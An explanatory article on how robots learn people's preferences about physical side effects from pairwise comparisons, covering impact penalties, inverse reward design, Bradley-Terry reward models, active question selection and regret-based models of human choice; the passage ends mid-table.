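# Learning what people think of a robot's physical side effects from labelled comparisons, and whether the learned preferences transfer

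## What is a physical side effect, and why ask people to compare outcomes?

Preference learning sets a robot's goals using people's judgements of its behaviour instead of a written formula. People compare two attempts at the same task and pick the better one. A program fits a scoring function to many such choices, and the robot then trains to score well. This is useful partly because a task description covers what the robot should achieve but omits everything it could break, spill or shift on the way. Researchers call these unwanted changes side effects.

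Suppose a robot has to fetch a mug from the far end of a kitchen table, and a vase stands directly between its gripper and the mug. The robot follows a *policy*, a rule (usually a neural network) that picks its next movement from what the cameras show. A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt. The *outcome* is what the attempt leaves behind, here the mug in its owner's hand and the vase upright, shifted or in pieces. Engineers train the policy by adjusting it to collect more *reward*, a number that rates what happened.

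If the reward counts only the arrival of the mug, with a little extra for speed, the best policy may go straight through the vase. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes almost the same problem, in which a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase of water in its path. A reward that covers only one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the others, so breaking the vase can be optimal even if it saves very little time. This can happen without any malfunction. In the version in *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019), the robot correctly predicts that the vase will break, but its reward includes no penalty for breaking it, so better cameras and steadier grippers would not help.

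Robotics benchmarks often leave out side effects too. *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) points out that a policy can finish its task by disturbing some other object and still get a perfect score on the standard success rate.

### Damage, disturbance and risk

From here on, a side effect means a change to the surroundings, or a risk to them, that the task did not require and that people would mind. Moving the mug is not a side effect because the task required it, and neither is the air the arm stirs up, because nobody minds it. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, define the term similarly, as undesired effects beyond the intended ones. They sort side effects by seven properties, including severity, reversibility, and whether the effect is certain or probabilistic. For a robot in a home, three kinds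 are worth distinguishing.

Some side effects are permanent, like the shattered vase, which even a skilled robot cannot repair. A disturbance that someone can undo is milder. The robot might leave the vase at the wrong end of the table, or its arm might mark a wall, which then needs repainting that the robot may be unable to do itself. A third kind of side effect is a risk that did no harm this time, as when a robot carries a kitchen knife past someone's shoulder, blade outward and a hand's breadth away, and lays it down safely. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that brings a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics. People might prefer that it did not, even if it never uses the water there.

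The outcome of a robot's action does not show how risky the action was. If a robot carries a knife past someone, the kitchen looks the same afterwards whether the knife passed close or wide, and only the trajectory shows the difference. A score based on damage misses this risk too. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) presents a damage meter for household simulators. Every object starts with a health of 100 and loses some of it whenever force, heat or liquid exceeds that object's threshold, so a knife that passes close to someone without touching them registers no damage.

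A robot cannot determine from its sensors whether people would mind an effect, which is the last part of the definition. As Saisubramanian and colleagues note, a robot may detect that it scratched a wall and still have no information that the scratch is unwelcome.

### Why designers cannot write the whole list

Subtracting points for a broken vase would protect the vase, but the room also has electrical sockets and painted walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could identify and penalise every possible disruption. Shah and Krasheninnikov ask readers to try doing so for a robot waiter that earns one point per dish served, and more for serving quickly. Their own list, which they call incomplete, has the robot tracking dirt and oil onto clean furniture, knocking over a cabinet of wine bottles, and continuing to serve through a power cut.

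Saisubramanian and colleagues give three reasons why a designer lacks this knowledge beforehand. Side effects are hard to identify in advance, robots end up in places unlike those where their makers tested them, and what people mind varies by individual and culture. Robot vacuum cleaners have caused side effects while doing their job as their makers specified it. One in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. Another, in South Korea, caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a problem that came to light only after the product had gone on sale in Asia.

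Current benchmarks still depend on hand-written definitions, which have limitations. Li and colleagues count a collision when an object the task did not involve moves by more than 1 cm or turns by more than 0.1 radian (about six degrees), or when the robot keeps pressing on furniture with more than 10 newtons. This is better than counting every touch, and it works well for comparing policies. But a one-centimetre shift that is harmless to a sponge might knock a vase off the edge of a table. Balaji and colleagues' damage meter accounts for such differences better by allowing a separate threshold for each part of each object, but someone has to choose all those thresholds. Balaji and colleagues themselves describe hand-designed constraints as brittle and hard to scale across environments.

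### Three ways to avoid asking

Before turning to people's judgements, researchers looked for ways to get by without them.

One is a fixed penalty for changing the world. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the general form roughly as

reward = task reward − λ × d(state, baseline)

where the baseline is a state that counts as "no impact", d measures how far the actual state has moved from it, and λ sets how much that distance costs. The designer has to choose all three, and each choice can go wrong.

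If the baseline is the state at the start, the robot has a reason to resist every change, including changes it did not cause. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) tested such a penalty in a small grid world with a toy train running on a track. The simulated robot broke the train, because a broken train stays where it is. A better baseline is the state that would have come about if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing is not a safe standard for a robot driving a car on a highway, and this baseline also rewards the robot for undoing its own work. In a standard example, the robot earns its reward by lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls, then puts the vase back, since that is where the vase would have been. Similarly, the mug robot could hand over the mug, collect the reward and carry the mug back to the far end of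 the table. Designers can remove this incentive by restarting the "do nothing" comparison at every step, but that also removes the incentive for useful undoing, such as closing the front door after going out so that the wind does not knock over a vase indoors.

A deeper fault of the distance measure is that the size of a change doesn't determine how bad it is. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalised for each kilogram of waste. The controller may then choose a reaction that makes a little toxic waste over one that makes a lot of harmless waste. More sophisticated measures penalise only the loss of future options, but people sometimes want options used up. In the grid-world tests of Shah and colleagues, an agent with this type of penalty spared the train in an earlier test. In the harder version of a later test, it let the train run out of power because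 using a battery counted as a side effect.

Finally, the designer has to choose λ, the weight on the side-effect penalty. If λ is too high, the robot leaves the mug on the table, and if it is too low, the robot breaks the vase. The usable range can be so narrow that a designer who lowers λ step by step goes straight from a robot that does nothing to one that is unsafe. The robot also can't learn from any value of λ which changes people mind. Amodei and colleagues had already suggested learning the penalty across many tasks instead of fixing it by hand.

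A second substitute, *inverse reward design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), treats the designer's stated reward as evidence of what she meant. A designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind. Suppose she tested the mug robot only on tables without vases. A reward that ignores vases and one that punishes breaking them would have produced the same behaviour in all her tests, so the robot can't infer from the omission whether she cares about vases. Formally, the method assumes that the probability of her writing a particular reward rises exponentially with how well the resulting behaviour, in the test setting, would score on the reward she intends. Applying Bayes' rule then gives a probability distribution over intended rewards. The robot samples candidates from this distribution and plans for the worst one. Some candidates punish broken vases heavily, so the robot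 goes around any vase in its way.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried this on grid maps. The designer's map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while the test map also contained 5 per cent lava, which the stated reward did not cover. Robots that used the inference entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, although this advantage was harder to achieve when a classifier had first sorted the terrain into the known types. No human designers took part. The main weakness is that the robot avoids anything new, even something good, such as a pot of gold. In the kitchen, it would avoid an unfamiliar placemat as much as the vase. The method also assumes that the true reward is close to some weighted sum of features the robot can already compute.

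The third substitute infers people's preferences from the state of the room. People have lived in the kitchen for years, and the vase is intact. If its owner, whom Shah and colleagues call Alice, had not cared about it, she would probably have knocked it over by now while taking a shortcut. Their algorithm takes a single snapshot of the room, considers the sequences of actions by which Alice could have produced it, and finds the reward that makes the snapshot most probable. It then adds this inferred reward to the stated one. Unlike a fixed penalty, the combined reward can distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones. In the tests, the robot kept the train supplied with batteries, and it picked apples because some were already in a basket.

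The algorithm failed on a vase that stood far from any route Alice was likely to take. She would not have broken that vase anyway, so finding it intact was no evidence of what she wanted, and the simulated robot walked through it. When the algorithm did not know where Alice had started and allowed for every possible starting point, it avoided the vase again. Alice is a character in a grid world, and the algorithm needs hand-coded features and a full model of how that world works. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced much of that with learned components and recovered movement skills for simulated bodies, in some cases from one snapshot, but they did not test household side effects. They also acknowledge that if Bob's room is messy because he is busy, the mess does not show how clean he would like it, and more computing power would not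 solve this problem.

All of this work is five to nine years old. More recent work on how people prefer things to be arranged again uses input from people. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) separates four reasons behind the way people arrange objects at home: practical fit, habit, related use and common expectation. A planner that used participants' own preferences on these produced arrangements close to theirs. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) lets a person correct a robot by deliberately moving things in the scene.

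### What a comparison offers

In a labelled comparison, the person who has the missing fact supplies it by choosing between two attempts. In attempt A, the mug arrives after 20 seconds and the vase ends up at the edge of the table. In attempt B, the mug takes 35 seconds but the vase has not moved, and the judge picks B.

People who compare a robot's finished attempts don't have to demonstrate the task themselves, so they need no skill with the controls. Demonstrating a good outcome is harder than recognising one, and a demonstration can misrepresent what the person wants. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) simulated people who could see only a short way around the thing they were steering, or who could change their input only every so often. Their demonstrations fell short of their aims, and a robot that assumes such demonstrations show exactly what the person wants will learn their flaws too.

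The judge did not have to name a number either. Few people could say how many seconds a vase is worth. Saisubramanian and colleagues list this as a difficulty, because the task and the side effect are measured in different units and the right balance depends on how much the user will tolerate. Choosing λ poses the same problem. The judge accepted a 15-second delay to save the vase when she chose B, and further pairs can narrow down the longest delay she would accept. She can also prefer an attempt in which the robot wiped up a spill, even though a fixed penalty might count the wiping as a disturbance. If she watches the whole trajectory, she can object to the knife.

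Her answers take time to collect, and they are imperfect data. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which surveys work on human-robot collaboration, finds noise and bias across the feedback methods. It also finds that researchers currently collect real human feedback on simulations and mock-ups of the intended system. She also doesn't give a reason for her choice. She may have chosen B because the vase stayed put, or because the arm moved more slowly and looked more careful.

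People can't judge every pair of attempts in every kitchen, so a *reward model*, a function fitted to the choices they did make, has to score the attempts they never saw. We therefore need to test whether the model has learned to respond to the vase or to something that merely correlated with it, and whether it still works when the room, task or robot changes.

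## How does a set of labelled pairs become a reward model?

Learning from comparisons usually runs as a loop. Once the policy has trained on the reward model, it makes new attempts, which people then judge in pairs.

In 2011, two groups independently introduced the idea of inferring a goal from such comparisons, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). A program can also skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly from people's choices, which has lately become popular for language models. But a separate reward model has practical advantages, because fitting it is an ordinary supervised learning problem and researchers can test it before any robot acts on it.

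### Collecting attempts and recording choices

The recorded attempts have to differ in ways that people care about. If the mug robot doesn't touch the vase in any of them, the judge never sees a broken vase, and we can't learn from her choices how much she minds one. An untrained policy provides some crude variety because it moves almost at random. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) took a quarter of the comparisons for their simulated robots from untrained policies.

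Random movement is a bad idea in a real kitchen, so a person may have to steer the robot through a first attempt. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) uses demonstrations to get a rough idea of what the person wants, then refines it with comparisons. Starting from a single demonstration made learning significantly faster in three simulated tasks.

The judge then watches clips of two attempts and answers either an open question ("which is better overall?") or one about a specific criterion, such as carefulness. In the 2017 study, judges could pick either clip, call them equal, or say that they couldn't tell. The program stored a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded the pairs that judges couldn't compare.

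### The Bradley–Terry model

People who compare the same two attempts don't always agree, and one person may answer differently on another day. The fit therefore needs a rule that turns scores into probabilities of choice. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which Ernst Zermelo had already studied in the 1920s as a way of rating players in tournaments:

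P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j)))

Here i and j are the two attempts, r_i and r_j are the scores that the reward model gives them, exp is the exponential function, and P is the probability that the judge picks i. P depends only on the difference between the scores. If the scores are equal, the judge is equally likely to pick either attempt. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring attempt a 73 per cent chance of being picked, and a gap of 3 gives it 95 per cent. Chess ratings similarly use the difference between two players' points to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

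To find the scores, the program minimises a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the recorded choices:

loss = − Σ [ y · log P(i preferred to j) + (1 − y) · log P(j preferred to i) ]

The sum Σ runs over all labelled pairs, and log is the natural logarithm. The label y is 1 if the judge picked i, 0 if she picked j, and ½ if she called it a tie. The lower the probability the model gave to the judge's choice, the more that pair adds to the loss. Statisticians call this loss the negative log-likelihood.

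Suppose the mug robot's attempts end in three ways. In outcome A, the robot delivers the mug and the vase is intact. In B, it delivers the mug but breaks the vase. In C, it leaves the mug where it was and the vase is intact. Judges pick A over B in 19 of 20 comparisons, and A over C in 16 of 20.

The loss on those 20 labels depends on the gap between A and B. A gap of zero gives a loss of 13.9. A gap of 5 gives 5.1, almost all of it from the one judge who picked B, because the model is then almost certain of A. The loss is lowest, at 3.97, when the gap is 2.94 and the model's probability for A is exactly 19 in 20. In general, when these are the only labels linking two outcomes, the best gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses.

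| Pair | Labels | Score gap | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 19 of 20 | ln 19 = 2.94 | 95% |
| A over C | 16 of 20 | ln 4 = 1.39 | 80% |
| C over B | none | ln 4.75 = 1.56 | 83% |

The 40 answers compare A with B and A with C, but the model can also predict how a judge would choose between B and C. B is 2.94 below A and C is 1.39 below A, so C is about 1.56 above B, which the formula converts into an 83 per cent chance that a judge prefers C. This prediction depends on the assumption that one number per outcome explains every choice, and other theories of how people choose would give different figures.

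Large gaps are also sensitive to single answers. If one more judge had picked the broken vase, A would have won 18 of 20 and the gap would have fallen from 2.94 to 2.20. Lopsided results like this are common for serious side effects, since nearly everyone prefers the intact vase. A few stray answers can therefore strongly affect how bad the damage appears.

### What the labels leave open

The labels don't determine where zero lies on the scale. Adding 100 to all three scores leaves every gap, and so every prediction, unchanged. This is harmless if each attempt gets a single score, because the ranking stays the same. But many reward models score every moment and add up the results. Adding a constant to every moment's score then favours long attempts, or short ones if the constant is negative, and comparisons between clips of equal length can't show the error. Christiano and colleagues shifted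 their scores to average zero. They also made all episodes the same length, but they did this because an early ending could reveal what the task was.

The size of the gaps depends on how consistent the judges are. Some versions of the formula multiply the gap by a number β, which is higher for more careful judges. Only the product of β and the gap affects the predictions, so the labels aren't enough to determine each one separately. If distracted judges had picked A over B in only 15 of 20 labels, the gap would have been 1.10 instead of 2.94, even if they cared just as much about the vase. A gap therefore has meaning only relative to other gaps from similarly reliable judges. If careful people judged the vase pairs and careless people judged the mug pairs, the model would overstate the importance of the vase compared with the mug.

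Unanimous answers cause a different problem, because the best-fitting gap is then infinite. If all 20 judges pick A over B, the loss falls from 0.97 at a gap of 3 to 0.05 at a gap of 6, and it keeps falling towards zero as the gap grows. In practice, engineers *regularise* the fit by adding a penalty for extreme values. If the penalty is 0.1 times the square of each gap, the fitted gap between A and B is about 3.4, compared with about 5.2 if the multiplier is 0.01. The judges gave the same answers in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the engineer's choice of penalty.

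That choice can affect how the robot behaves, because training maximises the policy's average score. Suppose the only way to the mug carries some risk of breaking the vase, and the robot can try or leave the mug. With the original labels, a broken vase lowers the score by 2.94 and an undelivered mug lowers it by 1.39. Trying therefore has the better average score whenever the risk is below 47 per cent (1.39 divided by 2.94). Many vase owners would find that risk unacceptable, but nobody asked the judges about gambles. With the unanimous labels, the robot would accept a risk of up to 39 per cent under the stronger penalty and 26 per cent under the weaker one.

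Christiano and colleagues regularised their networks by penalising large weights, adjusting the penalty so that the loss on held-out labels stayed between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the labels used for fitting. They also assumed that a judge answers at random 10 per cent of the time, because people sometimes slip even when the choice is obvious. Under that assumption, no outcome has more than a 95 per cent chance of winning. In the mug example, A's 19 wins out of 20 are exactly 95 per cent, so random answering would fully account for the one odd answer, and the gap between A and B would again be infinite without a penalty. The gap between A and C would rise only from 1.39 to 1.61.

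### Hand-chosen features and neural networks

Three outcomes need only three scores, but real attempts never repeat exactly. The reward model therefore has to compute a score from a description of the attempt, and the designer decides what the description includes.

In the older approach, the designer picks a few measurable *features*. Bıyık writes the score of a trajectory ξ as

R_w(ξ) = f_w(Φ(ξ))

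where Φ(ξ) is the list of feature values for that trajectory, f is a function such as a weighted sum, and w holds the weights that the program learns from the comparisons. For the mug robot, two features could be whether the mug arrived and whether the vase broke. The labels above then give a weight of +1.39 for the mug and −2.94 for the breakage. With these weights, the model can also score a fourth outcome, in which the robot breaks the vase and never delivers the mug. It comes out 4.33 below A.

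A model with so few weights needs few labels, and its designer can check whether the weights make sense. The program can also keep a probability distribution over the possible weights instead of a single best guess, which shows how uncertain the estimate still is. Bıyık uses this approach, but notes that the computation becomes impractical when there are many weights.

The drawback of hand-chosen features is that the model can't learn about anything they leave out. If the designer didn't include a feature for marks on the wall, no number of comparisons will teach the model to penalise them. Comparisons were supposed to spare designers from listing every side effect, but designers who choose the features by hand still have to do part of that listing.

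A weighted sum can also be too simple even when the features are right. Bıyık had people teach a robot a version of mini-golf with eight targets by comparing its shots. The shot that maximises a weighted sum always lies near a corner of the region the robot can reach, so the model could not represent a person whose favourite target was in the middle. A Gaussian process, a more flexible model that doesn't assume a fixed formula, predicted people's choices significantly better after 15 questions each. A household robot could have the same problem with speed, since many people would prefer a speed between its slowest and its fastest.

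A neural network can learn its own features from raw data. For simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues used a small network with two layers of 64 units, which took the robot's observations and actions as input. For video games, they used a larger network that took four consecutive frames at a time, each 84 by 84 pixels. Newer systems often start from a network that has already learned to recognise objects in photographs. The image-based model in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) does this, turning each frame into 512 numbers before scoring it. It needed 150 labelled pairs before the main round of questions began, whereas the paper's models for simpler inputs needed eight. A network that takes images as input can also base its scores on anything in the picture that happens to go with the preferred attempts, a problem covered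 in a later section.

A neural network still can't respond to something absent from its input. Zhou and Biyik also tested their method on recordings of real robot arms doing jobs such as putting a block in a bowl. The input was seven numbers giving the gripper's position, its orientation and how far it was open. They labelled the data by pairing a successful attempt with a failed one and counting the success as preferred. This was a fair test of whether the method works on real robot data, but neither the input nor the labels showed whether the arm had knocked something over.

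The judge also sees only part of what the robot does. The standard versions of the tasks in the 2017 study penalise a robot for using large forces in its joints. Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because a person watching a video cannot see those forces. For the same reason, comparing videos may not teach a robot to hold a wine glass gently if the glass doesn't break either way.

### Single frames, short clips and whole attempts

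Most neural reward models give a score to each moment and add the scores up. The sum takes the place of r_i in the Bradley–Terry formula:

r_i = r(o_1, a_1) + r(o_2, a_2) + … + r(o_k, a_k)

Here o_t is what the robot observes at step t, a_t is the action it takes, and k is the number of steps. Summing over steps lets the policy receive a reward at each one, which makes training easier than a single reward at the end would. But the sum fits poorly with side effects that happen in an instant and last.

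Suppose an attempt takes 20 seconds, recorded at ten frames a second, and the vase breaks at second 18. Only the last 20 of the 200 frames show the shards. If the model penalises each frame with shards in it, a total penalty of 2.94 is about 0.15 per frame. If the vase breaks at second 5 instead, the shards appear in 150 frames, and the same penalty per frame adds up to 22. The damage is the same, but the penalty is more than seven times as large. Training a robot on these scores would encourage it to delay a breakage, even if the delay did the owner no good.

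One solution is to score the change from one time step to the next, so that the robot is penalized once, when the vase breaks. Another is to score the whole trajectory. Bıyık points out that a trajectory's score doesn't have to be a sum over time steps. It can depend on whether the vase is upright in the final frame, or on how close a knife ever came to a person, which a sum over time steps can't express.

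Clip length also matters. Christiano and colleagues showed people clips of one to two seconds. In their experiments, longer clips gave the model more information per comparison but less per frame. People shown very short clips spent most of their time working out what was going on, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which viewing time began to grow in proportion to the clip's length.

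Short clips work well for a walking robot, because a second of walking shows whether it walks well. But a 1.5-second clip drawn at random from the mug robot's 20-second attempt has only about an 8 per cent chance of including the moment when the vase breaks. Later clips might show the shards, but people in the 2017 study were instructed to judge only what they saw happen. If a video-game character had died before the clip began, they were to treat the clip as average play. Under the same rule, a robot moving smoothly past a vase it has already broken would get an average mark.

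Showing the whole attempt avoids this, but the judge gives one answer about hundreds of frames, and the program has to infer which frames mattered. Averaging over frames, a common way to shorten the input, makes this harder. The image-based version of Zhou and Biyik's method averages its 512 numbers over a clip of ten frames. A breakage that shows only in the last frame contributes one tenth of that average. In an average over the mug attempt's 200 frames, the shards would contribute one tenth if the vase broke at second 18, and one two-hundredth if it broke just before the recording stopped.

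### The 2017 study

Before 2017, researchers had mostly applied learning from comparisons to small problems, often with hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues showed that the approach also worked with neural networks on much more complex tasks. The systems in their 2017 study are now outdated, but much of the later work, including the training of language models on human feedback, still starts from its formula and training loop.

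The researchers tested eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged body hop forward, and seven Atari games. Each task had a built-in reward, which they withheld from the robot so that they could use it afterwards to measure the robot's performance. For most tasks, contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm judged the comparisons. Each comparison took them three to five seconds, and the human labelling for a task took between 30 minutes and five hours.

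The robot tasks used 700 human labels each, and the resulting policies came close to those trained on the built-in reward. Human labels were between half as efficient and just as efficient as simulated labels computed from that reward, except on a four-legged walker task, where they were better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that stood upright. The games used 5,500 human labels each, and the results were more mixed. In *Qbert*, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

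In the most striking result, the one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. Nobody had a formula for a good backflip, so the robot learned from 900 comparisons, made in under an hour. The researchers supplied these labels themselves, as well as those for two of the eight standard robot tasks. Each result with human labels came from a single training run, so it doesn't show how much the outcome would vary between runs.

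The study used comparisons from real people but didn't test side effects. The robot tasks had nothing to break, and the contractors followed written priorities, such as moving to the right first and staying high second. The study showed that a modest number of comparisons can communicate a goal, but not whether judges without written priorities would notice a cracked vase and mark the robot down for it.

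### Training the policy and going round again

Once the reward model exists, an ordinary reinforcement learning program can train the policy on it. The policy tries many actions, the model scores the results, and the program makes high-scoring actions more likely. Christiano and colleagues collected labels on less than 1 per cent of the robot's experience, and the model scored the rest.

One round of labelling isn't enough, because training changes what the robot does. The first labels describe the clumsy attempts of an untrained policy. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that no judge has compared, and the reward model has to extrapolate its scores there. Christiano and colleagues tested what happens when all the labels come from the start of training. In the game of *Pong*, the reward model sometimes captured only half of the goal, so the policy learned to avoid losing points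 but not to win any, which led to rallies that went on indefinitely.

Something similar could happen in the kitchen. In early attempts, the robot might break the vase by swinging its arm wildly, and the model would learn from the labels to penalise fast movement near the vase. A better-trained policy might then push the vase slowly aside until it hung over the edge of the table. No judge would have seen that behaviour yet, so the model might give it a high score. Showing people some of the new attempts lets them label such behaviour as bad.

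For this reason, the 2017 study collected labels throughout training, at a decreasing rate. For the games, it also used only the latest 3,000 labels, so that the model would give enough weight to recent behaviour.

Some robots learn only from existing recordings, to avoid the cost and danger of new attempts. The program scores the recordings with the reward model and trains a policy on the scored data. Zhou and Biyik did this with reward models from five fitting methods. The models differed clearly in how well they predicted preferences, but the resulting policies performed about equally well, at or slightly below the level of policies trained on the true reward. A reward model that predicts people's choices better therefore doesn't guarantee a better robot. The similar performance may be partly due to the recordings, because if they contain mostly expert behaviour, this kind of training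 largely imitates the expert whatever the scores are.

### Choosing which pairs to ask about

A hundred recorded attempts make 4,950 possible pairs, and labelling most of them would improve the model very little. In many pairs, the robot takes nearly the same path in both attempts. In others, the answer is so obvious that the model already predicts it. A choice between two attempts carries at most one bit of information, so *active learning* methods try to select the pairs whose answers would be most useful.

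Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the labels. They considered ten times as many pairs as they needed and showed people the ones on which the three models disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

A more principled method calculates how much information an answer should provide. For a possible question Q with answer y, the expected gain is

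gain(Q) = H(y | Q) − average over w of H(y | Q, w)

H is *entropy*, which measures uncertainty in bits, and w is one of the many candidate reward models that fit the answers so far. The first term is the overall uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the right candidate were known. The gain is therefore high when each candidate assigns a high probability to one answer but the candidates disagree about which.

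Suppose two candidates explain the judge's earlier choices equally well. One rewards an intact vase, and the other rewards slow arm movements. If the program shows her two equally slow attempts that both leave the vase intact, each candidate gives either answer a 50 per cent chance. The uncertainty about her answer is one bit, and it would still be one bit if the program knew which candidate was right, so the gain is zero. If the program instead pairs a fast attempt that spares the vase with a slow one that breaks it, the vase candidate gives the fast attempt a 95 per cent chance of being chosen, and the speed candidate gives it 5 per cent. The uncertainty is again one bit, but knowing the right candidate would reduce it to 0.29 bits, so the gain is 0.71 bits, and her answer will largely settle whether she was choosing based on the vase or the speed.

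The first of these pairs is also annoying to judge, because the attempts are so alike. Bıyık compared this information-based method with an earlier one that tries to rule out as many candidate models as possible but ignores whether a person can answer the question. The earlier method often produced pairs in which both options were almost equally good or equally bad. In user studies, people found the information-based questions significantly easier, and they preferred the behaviour of the robot that had learned from them. In the mini-golf study, after 15 questions per person, the model that chose its own questions predicted people's choices significantly better than the same kind of model with random questions.

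Those models had few parameters or worked from hand-chosen features. Neural networks are harder because the calculation needs many candidate models, and training each one separately is slow. Zhou and Biyik avoid most of that work by first training one network briefly on eight labelled pairs and recording how its weights change. They then find the 200 directions in which the weights varied most and track uncertainty only along those directions. After each answer, they revise the estimate with an *extended Kalman filter*, a standard method for updating estimates from noisy measurements. The program can then draw any number of candidate networks without further training.

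The tests covered 12 simulated tasks, including walking, twirling a pen with a robot hand and navigating a maze. Each test allowed 60 questions. A program simulated the judges by picking the clip with the higher true reward, with enough noise to make roughly 5 to 15 per cent of the answers wrong. The method predicted held-out preferences significantly better than three of the four methods it was compared with. It did about as well as the fourth, which took about 13 hours for a job the new method finished in 12 minutes.

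With the new method, choosing the questions worked only slightly better than asking random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). With a group of five separately trained networks, the advantage of choosing was about 12 times as large and highly significant. The new method may learn so efficiently from any question that the choice matters less.

Zhou and Biyik then replaced the simulated judges with a crowd of real people online. None of the five methods predicted these people's labels well, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suggest that people in the crowd wanted different things, while each method assumes a single set of preferences. This explanation would fit the mini-golf study, where the program learned from one person at a time and choosing the questions did help. But the two studies also differ in their tasks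 and models, and ordinary labelling mistakes could have had the same effect. A household robot could avoid disagreement between judges by learning from one owner, but that owner would have to answer all the questions.

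## What do people's choices reveal about side effects, and what do they miss?

A label records which clip a judge picked. To infer a reward from such labels, a program must also assume what she was comparing. If that assumption is wrong, the reward model can fit her answers and still be wrong about how much she minds a broken vase.

### Two models of what judges compare

The formula that adds up scores over a clip already contains one such assumption, which is that the judge tends to pick the clip with more total reward. Researchers call this total the *partial return* because it covers only part of an attempt. It leaves out the situation at the start of the clip and what was likely to happen after the clip ended.

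In 2022, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that judges instead prefer the clip with less *regret*, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. If nothing is left to chance, the formula is

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

where V(start) is the most reward that any policy could still collect from the clip's opening situation, and V(end) is the same quantity for its closing situation. If every move in a clip is the best one available, its regret is zero. The same logistic formula as before then turns the difference in regret into a probability of choice.

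Suppose the mug's owner gives 30 points for a delivered mug and subtracts 1 for each second, 2 for a scuffed table and 20 for a broken vase. She watches two clips of two seconds each. In clip A, the arm starts from rest and accelerates straight at the vase. Nothing has broken when the clip ends, but the arm can no longer stop in time. In clip B, the arm is already rushing at the vase when the clip begins. It swerves and misses the vase but scuffs the table.

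| | Clip A: heads for the vase | Clip B: swerves away |
|---|---|---|
| Best total still possible at the start | 20 | 18 |
| Partial return | −2 | −4 |
| Best total still possible at the end | 4 | 22 |
| Regret | 18 | 0 |

At the start of clip A, a careful ten-second detour would have earned 30 − 10 = 20 points. By the end of the clip, the robot needs six more seconds and will break the vase on the way, which leaves 30 − 6 − 20 = 4 points. In clip B, the arm's best option from the start was to take ten seconds and scuff the table, for 18 points, and it is on course to do that.

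The judge has an 88 per cent chance of picking clip A under the partial return model, because the scuff is the only damage in either clip, but she almost certainly picks clip B under the regret model. Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with one car that is speeding towards a brick wall and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. They suspect that most readers will prefer the second.

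If the owner picks clip B, a program based on partial return can attribute her choice only to what happened within the two seconds. It might infer that she doesn't mind scuffs, or that she dislikes fast movement. A penalty on fast movement would also slow the robot down in an empty room. A later section discusses what this means for reusing a learned reward.

The two models agree when both clips start from the same situation and run to the end of the attempt, again assuming nothing is random. Showing whole attempts therefore removes this ambiguity.

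The models disagree more when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a shortcut past the vase takes eight seconds instead of ten but has a one in five chance of breaking it. On average, the robot loses 4 points of vase to save 2 points of time. In the recording, the vase survives, so the shortcut earns 22 points and the detour earns 20. Under partial return, the judge picks the shortcut with 88 per cent probability. The general form of regret averages over everything that could have happened, so the shortcut has a regret of 2 and the judge picks the detour with 88 per cent probability. A third rule, *change in expected return*, compares the prospects at the start with the actual outcome. Luck affects this measure, so it favours the shortcut here, although it would have agreed with regret in the two-second clips.

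Judging by results also hides how much risk a person accepts. An owner who judges this way ranks a successful shortcut above the detour, and the detour above a broken vase, whether she thinks the gamble is sensible or reckless. Knox and colleagues prove that if people always pick the clip with the higher partial return, even an unlimited number of answers may not reveal whether a gamble is worth taking.

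### Which model fits real choices better?

To find out how people actually choose, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They used a computer game in which a delivery van moves around a ten-by-ten grid. Players gained 50 points for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, which also ended the game. They lost 1 point for each move on road and 2 for each move on brick, and coins and roadblocks changed the score slightly. Participants first learned these values as dollar amounts and drove the van themselves. Each then judged 40 to 50 pairs of short clips from the game.

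After dropping people who had misunderstood the game or made certain errors, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people. They used the same loss as in the previous section to measure how well each model predicted choices that they had not used to set its scale.

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Typical probability given to the judge's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
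| Regret | 0.57 | 56% |
| Three adjustable weights | 0.55 | 58% |

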